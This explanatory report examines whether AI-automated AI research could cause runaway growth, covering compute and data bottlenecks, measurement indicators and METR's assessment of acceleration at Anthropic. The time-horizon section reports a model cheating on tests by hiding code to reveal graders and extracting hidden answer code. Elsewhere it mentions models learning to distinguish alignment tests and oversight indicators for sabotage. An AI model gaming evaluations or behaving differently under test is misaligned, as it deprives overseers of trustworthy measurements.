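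The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research money on the compute side. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are using it to replace something else, but if they do so as it gets more expensive, they probably can't do without it.

Better algorithms wouldn't solve the problem in the second version, because they make experiments and frontier training runs more efficient by the same proportion. A company could still run only the same number of experiments at frontier scale. Better extrapolation could help, though. If an experiment a thousandth the size of a frontier run predicts the result of the full run, the company can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu treat the accuracy of such predictions as fixed, but AI researchers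 might improve it. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, although researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works as frontier runs keep growing.

The data can't show which version is right. The weakest input is research compute, for which Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This especially weakens the second version, because using a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run never changed. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result.

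Parker Whitfill co-authored both the estimates of $r$ and the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so these findings are not fully independent. Experiments inside AI companies would be better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find.

### Data

AI companies may run short of data even if they have enough chips. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People could write more examples for models to learn from, but they may struggle to do so for models that outperform them.

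Companies can replace some of this data with synthetic data, which AI systems generate. According to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, this seems to work fairly well in mathematics and coding, because checking an answer is easier than finding it. A model can write many problems and solutions, and a program can keep only the solutions that pass. Companies also build virtual environments in which a model learns by trial and error, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours.

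AI research resembles coding in some respects, since an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improved. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, argues that AI research is therefore the kind of work AI will soon master. He expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than exist today. That would relieve the shortage of data, but when an idea can be tested only by training a large model, gathering more data about which ideas work requires more compute.

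It is also unclear how much software progress depends on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite work suggesting that most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the same data, in which case data may not become a bottleneck. Ho and Whitfill think an explosion would be less likely if most progress came from better data, although AI systems could help filter and improve it. A shortage of data seems harder to avoid in fields such as biology, where feedback from the real world is slow and costly. The loop could still accelerate in software while progress in biology fell behind.

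### Tasks that are hard to automate

A few tasks that only people can do could limit the speed of a whole research project. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and ten of them require a person. If AI systems did the remaining work instantly, the project would still take ten days. The speedup could be at most tenfold, however many AI systems worked on the project.

The limit would rise if AI systems gradually took over the last ten days as well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this possibility by separating two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency means the same compute supplies more AI research, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. When technology improves by 1 percent, that share shrinks by $\mu$ (mu) percent, where $\mu$ is called the capability elasticity.

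If $\mu$ were 1 in the example, each doubling of technology would halve the days that require a person, from ten to five and then to 2.5. The maximum speed-up would rise from tenfold to 20-fold and then 40-fold. If $\mu$ were zero, the maximum would stay at tenfold, because extra efficiency would only provide more copies of a system that can't do the remaining work. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments, which could hold back research even if there were no tasks left that required a person.

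Nobody has good measurements of $\mu$. Tom Davidson and colleagues have shown in theory that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues cite this result but say there is no empirical data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. Today, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Tasks that AI systems can't do yet would count against runaway growth only if the systems stopped improving on them.

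### Steps that take a fixed time

Patel estimates that automated researchers, working around the clock at about ten times human speed, would each do roughly 50 times as much work per week as a person. They would still have to wait for training runs, which can take three months or more.

The time needed to train each new system could soon become a problem. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, software quality doubles every half month by the ninth doubling. If each new system required a three-month training run, a single run would have to deliver six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement, to keep up that pace.

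In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson suggest that companies might deal with long experiments and training runs by progressively shortening them, since better algorithms have historically made both more efficient. If better software halves the compute needed every 4.5 months, a run that takes three months today would take about six weeks 4.5 months from now. This assumes the company trains a model of the same capability, because a better one would use some of the saved compute for more training.

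Companies can also keep improving an existing model without repeating pretraining. How far either approach could go is unclear. But if progress can accelerate until the rounds can't get any shorter, as Ord expects, steps that take a fixed time seem more likely to limit the speed of an explosion than to prevent it.

### Is an explosion implausible in principle?

Some critics doubt that an intelligence explosion would happen even with more advanced technology. I. J. Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow from machines that design better machines. A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy counters that designing machines might be like playing chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains.

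In the post's example, the speed of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. If intelligence rose from 10 units to 1,000, the machine would improve itself only three times as fast. Every machine would still design a better one, but progress would be barely faster than linear. The author thinks such diminishing returns are very plausible but accepts that nobody knows for sure.

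*The Singularity is not coming*, by the AI researcher François Chollet, goes further and argues that scientific progress is linear even though the number of scientists has grown exponentially and each generation builds on earlier results. He expects a self-improving AI to stagnate for the same reason. In the growth equation, this would mean an $r$ close to zero, since the workforce would have to keep multiplying just to add the same amount of progress each year.

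This doesn't fit the record of AI software very well. In Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, training efficiency tripled every year while research inputs grew slightly faster, which suggests an $r$ close to 1. Chollet could answer that training efficiency is the wrong measure of progress, and that a threefold gain is only a modest step in intelligence. That is hard to rule out because there is no agreed unit of intelligence.

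He also says that the idea of an intelligence explosion makes no sense, given what intelligence is. Chalmers' version of the argument largely avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on treating intelligence as a single quantity.

Thorstad's complaint that the argument's growth assumptions are scientifically implausible was fair against Good and Chalmers, who had no measurements of the returns to AI research. The estimates of $r$ now give those assumptions some support, but not much after correcting for fixed compute. The objections from principle show that an explosion doesn't follow automatically from machines that design better machines, but whether the returns are too low in practice has to be measured.

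### A working loop can still be weak

Self-improvement is already happening on a small scale. AlphaEvolve, an agent that Google DeepMind built on language models, found algorithmic improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1 percent, according to Whitfill and Wu. This literally closes a loop, because an AI system helped speed up the training of systems like itself.

A 1 percent saving shortens a three-month training run by about one day. If AlphaEvolve found another 1 percent in every round, halving the training time would take 69 rounds. If each saving were half as large as the one before, the total saving would never exceed about 2 percent. The process would run away only if each improvement made the next one sufficiently larger or quicker to find, and finishing a training run one day earlier does very little to bring that about.

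AlphaEvolve is good evidence that AI systems can contribute to their own development, but not of runaway growth. It might understate what is possible, since a stronger system could find larger savings or combine many small ones.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises his case: OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of research, and each gain in capability should speed research up by less than the last. He also argues that faster progress would take exponentially more compute and money, and that there is no sign yet that progress is accelerating.

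His chart of the loop's strength links to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, who found a much smaller gap. In their model, research productivity rises about 9 percent for each index point, and the loop needs 15 percent to sustain itself.

Taking fixed compute into account is one way to get from their result to Naam's. If labour makes up only a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for OpenAI, the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported raises total research effort by about 60 percent. Spread over the 16 points that the company's models gained in that time, that is about 3 percent a point, a fifth of the amount needed to sustain the loop. If the engineers overestimated and the gain was really twofold, each point added about 1.5 percent, a tenth of the amount needed.

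Naam's range is plausible, but it depends on how well labour can replace compute, which is unresolved. The gap is also smaller if algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. The threshold would then be about 7 percent a point, and a contribution of 3 percent would fall short by a factor of less than two and a half.

Naam accepts that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. His statement that there was no sign of acceleration also needs updating, because in November, after his essay came out, METR attributed most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to AI.

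### What AI researchers expect

AI researchers also disagree about what could limit the loop. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews, and data in five. Some of those who mentioned compute saw it as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, while others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth.

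Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the main difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, because AI systems can already produce plenty. A doctoral student said that most research ideas are mediocre, a few are extremely valuable, and even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise those few in advance. If so, research judgement could be one of the human-only tasks that AI systems take over slowly.

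Participants in sixteen interviews raised technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two participants clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas. Company researchers have seen more of the recent progress first-hand, but they also have commercial reasons to be optimistic, and people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join those companies. Academics work in a culture that rewards scepticism, and some said that talking about an intelligence explosion could damage their reputation.

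The numbers are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal connections or recommendations. The interviews are also more than a year old, and AI systems have taken on much more research work since then.

The definition that participants heard was also ambiguous. It described an intelligence explosion as AI that builds better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". That wording fits steady exponential growth too, which isn't runaway growth. Participants who agreed that an explosion was possible may have been thinking of a loop with an $r$ of exactly 1 or one that accelerates, and their answers don't show which.

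## Which measurements would tell runaway growth from fast progress?

Steady exponential growth and runaway growth can look the same for years. Telling them apart takes a long series of measurements, along with a record of the staff and compute that went into each round of improvement.

### One speed-up or many?

Suppose a capability index rises 15 points in one year and 30 in the next. If it then rises 30 points every year, progress has sped up once. In runaway growth, the yearly gain would keep rising, perhaps to 45 points and then 60, with no added staff or compute from outside the loop. Both cases look the same for the first two years, so nobody could tell them apart before the third. The gain might also fall back to 15, which would suggest that the second year's gain included progress that would otherwise have come later.

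A straight line on a capability index such as the ECI can mean exponential growth. If each tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points, as Cunningham and colleagues assumed for the ECI, a fixed number of points a year means a fixed percentage gain in efficiency. At their rate of one tripling a year, efficiency would account for only about half of a 15-point rise in a year. Much of the rest would presumably come from larger training runs, which don't count towards runaway growth.

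AI progress has probably already had something like a one-off speed-up. Epoch AI fitted different curves to four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence in three of them that progress had sped up since 2023. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. So a new training method can bend the curve upwards in the same way as the first step of runaway growth. But several curves that keep bending upwards also fitted individual measures well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

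Companies are unlikely to stop hiring and buying chips for the sake of a cleaner measurement, so researchers have to estimate how much the added staff and chips contributed to progress and subtract it. The measurements also have to cover several generations of models. If each generation takes six months, three generations take a year and a half.

### Fourteen indicators

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed 14 indicators for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. They were meant to follow automation and its effects in general, but eight of them are relevant to runaway growth. The middle column of the table below follows from the definition of runaway growth.

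| Indicator | What runaway growth would look like | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace of progress** | | |
| Scores on AI research tasks | Gains get larger each period | More compute, leaked test questions, better scaffolds, cheating |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Falls by a larger percentage each period | Larger training runs, better data, more researchers |
| **Extent of automation** | | |
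| AI systems compared with people and mixed teams | AI systems working alone catch up with mixed teams | Tasks that suit AI, less skilled human participants |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Estimates rise with every new model | Enthusiasm for new tools, leading questions |
| How researchers spend their time | Less time on research tasks, more on directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
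| **Staff and compute** | | |
| Number of researchers | Flat or falling while progress speeds up | Less funding, changes in the job market |
| Share of compute that runs AI systems inside the company | Rises on a fixed stock of chips | Wasteful use, weak demand from customers |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Rises if the company needs fewer staff | Bigger training runs, more expensive chips |

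The compute needed for a fixed score is the most direct measure of pace. If it falls by 50 percent every year, progress is exponential. Falls of 50, 60 and then 70 percent would mean progress was accelerating, but larger training runs could be the cause. Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of $10^{15}$ operations, and 26 times as efficient in runs of $3 \times 10^{16}$. A company that made its training runs 30 times as large would therefore get about four times the efficiency gain from the same invention.

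Scores on research tasks are easier to collect but less reliable. Test questions can leak into the training data, and a better scaffold can raise a score without any change in the model. Bad work can also pass a benchmark. METR's *Notes* reports that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing solutions that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark.

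The extent of automation is a poor guide to the pace of progress. Anthropic reports that Claude leads 26 percent of its research, but this figure does not show how much sooner the next model will arrive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that automating the last human tasks could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the measured extent of automation. For example, going from 90 to 99 percent automation would raise the maximum speed-up from tenfold to 100-fold.

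Comparing AI systems working alone with mixed teams of people and AI helps to show whether people still add anything. If the people mostly check the AI's work and the mixed teams do better, human oversight is still improving the results. The comparison doesn't measure the effect of oversight if people and AI systems work on separate tasks.

Spending figures are easy for a company to compile but hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on staff, so compute is 60 percent of the total. If it doubles its compute budget to train a bigger model, that share rises to 75 percent without any new automation. In their later paper, Chan and colleagues ask for spending to be split more finely into people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI systems that do research. These figures would also help researchers estimate the returns to research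 effort.

Comparing the compute a company uses to run AI systems internally with the compute it uses to serve customers helps distinguish automation from ordinary business growth. OpenAI's 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used by internal coding models is probably a sign of automation, since it is too large to come from a modest change in priorities. But it only measures how much compute the models use, and the company could be getting little out of each extra hour of computing.

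Headcount could fall as AI takes over research, or rise because each researcher becomes more valuable while some tasks still need people. A growing staff is therefore not evidence against automation, but it makes it harder to tell whether AI caused a speed-up. The most convincing pattern would be a company whose efficiency gains kept getting larger while its staff and total compute stayed constant and a growing share of that compute went to running AI researchers.

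The other six indicators concern human oversight:

- how often the company's safeguards catch an AI system that testers have told to sabotage research
- how AI systems behave in tests for deception, sabotage and similar conduct
- how much AI contributes to high-stakes decisions, such as launching a training run
- how many faults AI-generated work contains, and how long people take to find them
- how often AI systems try to subvert real research
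- which actions AI systems may take without human approval

Greater AI involvement in decisions and wider permissions can also be signs of automation, but all six mainly concern loss of control and could get worse while progress was steady or even slow. Incident counts can also mislead, because better monitoring will find more incidents even if a company's systems behave no worse, and systems that evade detection will make the count too low. METR's *Notes* describe evidence that recent models are getting better at distinguishing alignment tests, which check for unwanted behaviour, from capability tests.

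Many of the 14 indicators lag behind events, so they may not show a worrying change until it is too late to do much about it. Companies would collect most of the data and might understate automation if they feared government intervention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises the further question of what value would indicate excessive risk. Without an agreed value, people can still disagree about whether to act after an indicator has risen for years.

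### How one model can bend a trend

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model announced in April 2026, describes how the company tested the model and includes a check for acceleration on the company's own capability index. Anthropic fitted one straight line to its best models' scores before a chosen break and another to the scores after it, then divided the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 would mean that the index was rising twice as fast after the break as before it.

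For the same scores, the ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break. The slope rose from about 15.5 points a year to 28.8 when the break was at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. It rose from 15.7 to 67.4 when the break was at Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

The larger figure depends almost entirely on two models that came out two months apart. Over two months, an error of two points in one score changes the slope by 12 points a year, which is most of the original trend. If the second model had come out a month later with the same score, the slope would have been a third lower.

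Anthropic says the error bars for Mythos Preview are quite large. It recalculated the index 100 times, each time using a random 80 percent of the benchmarks, and still considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the system card's method, explains that most of the benchmarks are below the model's level, so they show that Mythos Preview is better than earlier models but give little information about how much better. Anthropic also recalculated the index for each past release date using only the data available then. This is a useful check because every new model might look like a break in the trend when it first appears.

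Even a real bend could have causes other than AI doing research. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd suggests that it could reflect chance, Anthropic catching up after falling behind on the public index, or an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggests that it was much larger, and a company can't keep making its models bigger that quickly. Todd finds these explanations the most plausible but doesn't rule out a contribution from AI.

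Results from the next few models matter more than further analysis of Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview scored nearly six points above the old trend, while Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, scored about one point above it. That is only weak evidence of a return to the old pace, because Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview and so didn't extend the frontier.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that by November the public models alone were still consistent with a single step at Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's unreleased models were not. With those models included, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that the index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The longer series makes a fluke less likely, but runaway growth would require the index's growth rate to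 keep rising.

### How much of a speed-up is due to AI?

AI-attributable acceleration is the part of a speed-up in AI progress that comes from using AI rather than from more staff or compute. The most reliable way to measure the effect of AI tools is a randomised trial that withholds them from some of the work. Because chance decides which work gets AI help, differences in the people or the tasks should even out.

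*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a METR trial of this kind, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks on well-known software projects to which they regularly contributed. The tasks took two hours on average, and the developers defined each one before learning whether they could use AI for it. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent.

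That result is now out of date as a measure of AI tools. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new ones took 4 percent less. The 95 percent confidence intervals ran from 38 percent less to 9 percent more for the returning developers, and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new ones, so both results are consistent with no effect.

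The second trial probably underestimated the benefit because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do unaided. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save a quarter of the total time, but the trial would show no benefit if the developer submitted only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up.

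Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the selection worse. Some developers also struggled to report their hours, because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. METR believes the true speed-up was larger than in early 2025 but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much larger. It is considering shorter trials with better pay, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and trials in which each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Assigning AI by person would stop developers from holding back selected tasks, but it could discourage even more of them from joining.

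Even a perfect trial of this kind measures only how long people take to write software, which is one part of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment in which some research teams keep an older model, which would come closer to measuring research progress. Researchers would probably be just as reluctant to give up better tools, though. The teams would also have to keep their discoveries from each other, or those with the older model would benefit from work done with the newer one.

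Comparisons at fixed compute can rule out extra chips as the explanation for faster progress. A company could give two groups of researchers the same compute budget, allow only one group to use AI, and compare how much each improves a training method. Public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun offer a rougher comparison. Entrants try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware, and METR has classified which contributions came from humans and which from AI agents. Such contests are limited by their small scale, because an improvement to a small model may help a large one much more or much less.

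Another approach is to trace how individual advances were made. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic says this is its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details are confidential. It also checked early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. These were real but smaller than they had first seemed, and sometimes the model had only carried out an approach that a person had specified. Tracing works best for a few large advances and could miss thousands of small time savings that together let researchers try more ideas.

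Staff surveys capture those small savings, but METR's first trial showed that people judge them poorly. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain with Mythos Preview. Anthropic calculated that this gain would less than double the overall pace of progress, and that a doubling would take a gain roughly ten times larger.

The fourfold gain may be too high. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates a gain of about 1.6 times. Todd thinks this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. Surveys can also understate the gain because, as Chan, Padarath and colleagues point out, people may come to take AI help for granted or stop counting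 an automated task as part of their job.

Counting output avoids asking for opinions but requires assumptions about quality. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' output. He assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, so the true gain is smaller if AI systems write longer code for the same job. He notes that others at METR disagree with him.

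One sound estimate of AI's contribution can't settle whether growth is runaway, so a company would need to repeat its trial with each generation of AI, and the trend across trials would be the most useful result. Suppose that the current generation doubles the speed of research compared with research without AI, and that every later generation gives the same twofold speedup over that baseline. Progress would be faster than before, but its pace would have stopped rising. If the speedup went from 1.2 times to 1.5 and then to 2, that would fit an accelerating loop, provided that the models weren't improving mainly because of extra compute.

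### When public tests run out of range

Runaway growth can look like slowing progress on a test that models have nearly solved. If one model solves 97 of 100 tasks and the next solves 99, the second could be slightly better or far better.

Time horizons were meant to stay useful for longer, because they can keep rising as long as there are longer tasks to set. But if a model succeeds more than half the time on even the longest tasks METR has, the 50 percent point lies beyond the data and METR has to extrapolate. The longest task in the set is 30 hours, according to Todd.

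In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested with the same scaffold. It defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test or using methods forbidden by the task. In one case, the model hid code in its draft answers to reveal the tests that would grade them. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

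| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of between four and five doublings. If time horizons doubled every four months, the choice of how to score cheating would change the measured time horizon as much as a year and a half of progress. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so it doesn't solve the problem. The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

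None of the three scoring rules is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success rewards the model for finding a fault in the test. METR also believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two testers could get different results from the same model. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

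Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Testers can write longer tasks, but timing skilled people on work that takes weeks is slow and expensive, and new models may arrive before the tests are ready.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models and would not allow full automation of AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That was a reasonable way to judge one model, but detecting a break in the trend requires evidence that doesn't depend on the trend having continued.

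## What has been measured inside the AI companies so far?

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal records in the autumn of 2026. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speed-up was probably due to AI. Most of the other evidence is figures that the companies compiled and published themselves.

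### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They wanted to find out whether the company's progress had sped up, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to hold progress back soon. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

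Outsiders rarely see the kind of data that Anthropic shared. According to the summary that Mowshowitz quotes, it included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI systems had done on their own. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, which covered many topics but left out particularly sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld data because of its sensitivity.

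METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments. Anthropic did give it free use of its models, which METR mostly spent on analysing the data.

### A doubling of the pace

Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR takes this to mean that Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year. If the old pace was about 15.5 points a year, as in the system card for Mythos Preview, the new pace would be about 29 points a year.

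Outsiders can't repeat the calculation because the newest scores belong to models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that their training runs ended between July and October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a ratio of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its own figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models.

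If progress is still speeding up, each new model will make the fitted line steeper and the ratio will rise. But 1.7 is well inside METR's interval, so the difference could be chance. Kinniment and colleagues published newer METR evaluations on 20 November, but these cover public models, so they can't confirm how fast unreleased ones are improving.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out some sources of uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny, other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave ratios from 1.1, which is hardly a speed-up, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the speed-up. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores distort the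 comparison.

METR's overall judgement therefore has a wider range than the index alone would give. Most of the staff on the project think Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. They disagree among themselves, and at the start they were fairly sceptical that there would be a clear acceleration, because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute meant it would probably take a remarkable increase in other inputs.

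The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks, so progress on the index could be faster than progress on vaguer work, such as choosing a research direction. METR lists this as one reason its estimate could be too high. Another is that Anthropic may have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make any later pace look fast by comparison. In the other direction, METR notes that growth in the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that some growth rates seem to have risen again recently.

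### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current speed-up at Anthropic, perhaps about 80 percent. This is AI's share of the added speed, not its share of the research. If the company progresses at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80 percent of the added speed, it would progress at 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, AI's effect would be about 1.2 times, and if it were 3 times, about 2.1 times. This simple calculation leaves out whatever AI had already contributed before October 2025.

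Attributing the speed-up to AI depends partly on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but is less sure about the other causes. It thinks factors unrelated to AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. AI's share has grown since then, so the 80 percent figure applies to October 2026, not the whole period.

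Training compute was still growing, although METR found that its growth had not sped up. Compute for experiments and for running AI agents could have grown faster than before, and the statement about training compute doesn't cover either. METR's finding is therefore good evidence that AI is accelerating Anthropic's progress, but it doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating, or even continue at the present pace, if the company stopped buying chips.

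Anthropic had not automated its research either. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by making fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Most of what METR found is at the weakest level on the scale from assistance to runaway growth. This makes the size of the effect more striking, because many accounts of the feedback loop expect large gains only after AI systems take over most of the work. In an earlier review, published in May, METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of research accelerating substantially before full automation.

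### Twelve times as productive?

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Those who used the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, this was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

According to Infobae, METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain isn't a gain for the whole company. Someone who answers "12" may also be thinking of the tasks where AI helps most. If a researcher spends 20 hours a week on code and 20 on everything else, and AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the same work would take about 22 hours. The researcher would be not quite twice as productive overall.

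Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to the fourfold productivity figure that Anthropic published in April and suggests a stricter way to understand such claims. A true fourfold gain would help Anthropic as much as having all its technical employees work four times as fast without AI, including in meetings, thinking and writing. The post calls a gain of that size very unlikely. By the same standard, a 12-fold gain would mean that each employee gets through more than a week's work every day.

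Even if the 12-fold figure were right, it might not explain a doubling of the company's pace. If labour makes up a third of research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, 12 times the labour raises research effort about 2.3-fold, which fits METR's estimate. But Anthropic calculated in April that doubling its overall pace would take a productivity gain of roughly 40-fold. By that calculation, a 12-fold gain would fall well short, and other causes would have to account for the rest of the speed-up. METR says only that the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace.

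People outside the leading companies report smaller gains. METR's *Featured Research* describes a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median answers were that AI tools had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR gives reasons to doubt the size of that effect too. The survey doesn't contradict the polls at Anthropic, because it covers AI tools from early 2026 and measures value, not speed. But it suggests that most technical workers were far below a 12-fold gain at that time.

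### No clear bottleneck, for now

METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, compute for experiments, and data. It saw no evidence that any of these would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It also found no strong diminishing returns and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration.

This is probably the finding that bears most directly on runaway growth, but it is also one of the least certain. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it got more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current view. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

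Progress also won't necessarily accelerate just because there is no bottleneck. Anthropic's models could keep improving at a steady pace, twice the old one, for years without meeting any obstacle. One year of faster progress is too short a record to tell whether the pace will keep rising.

The doubling is evidence against the strictest version of the compute bottleneck. In one of Whitfill and Wu's two models, research needs labour and frontier-sized experiments in fixed proportions, so extra labour alone adds nothing. If that were true, AI assistance could hardly have sped up Anthropic's progress unless the company had also been able to run more large experiments. Better access to compute for experiments could still explain part of the doubling, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

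### What Anthropic removed

In exchange for access, METR gave Anthropic the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them.

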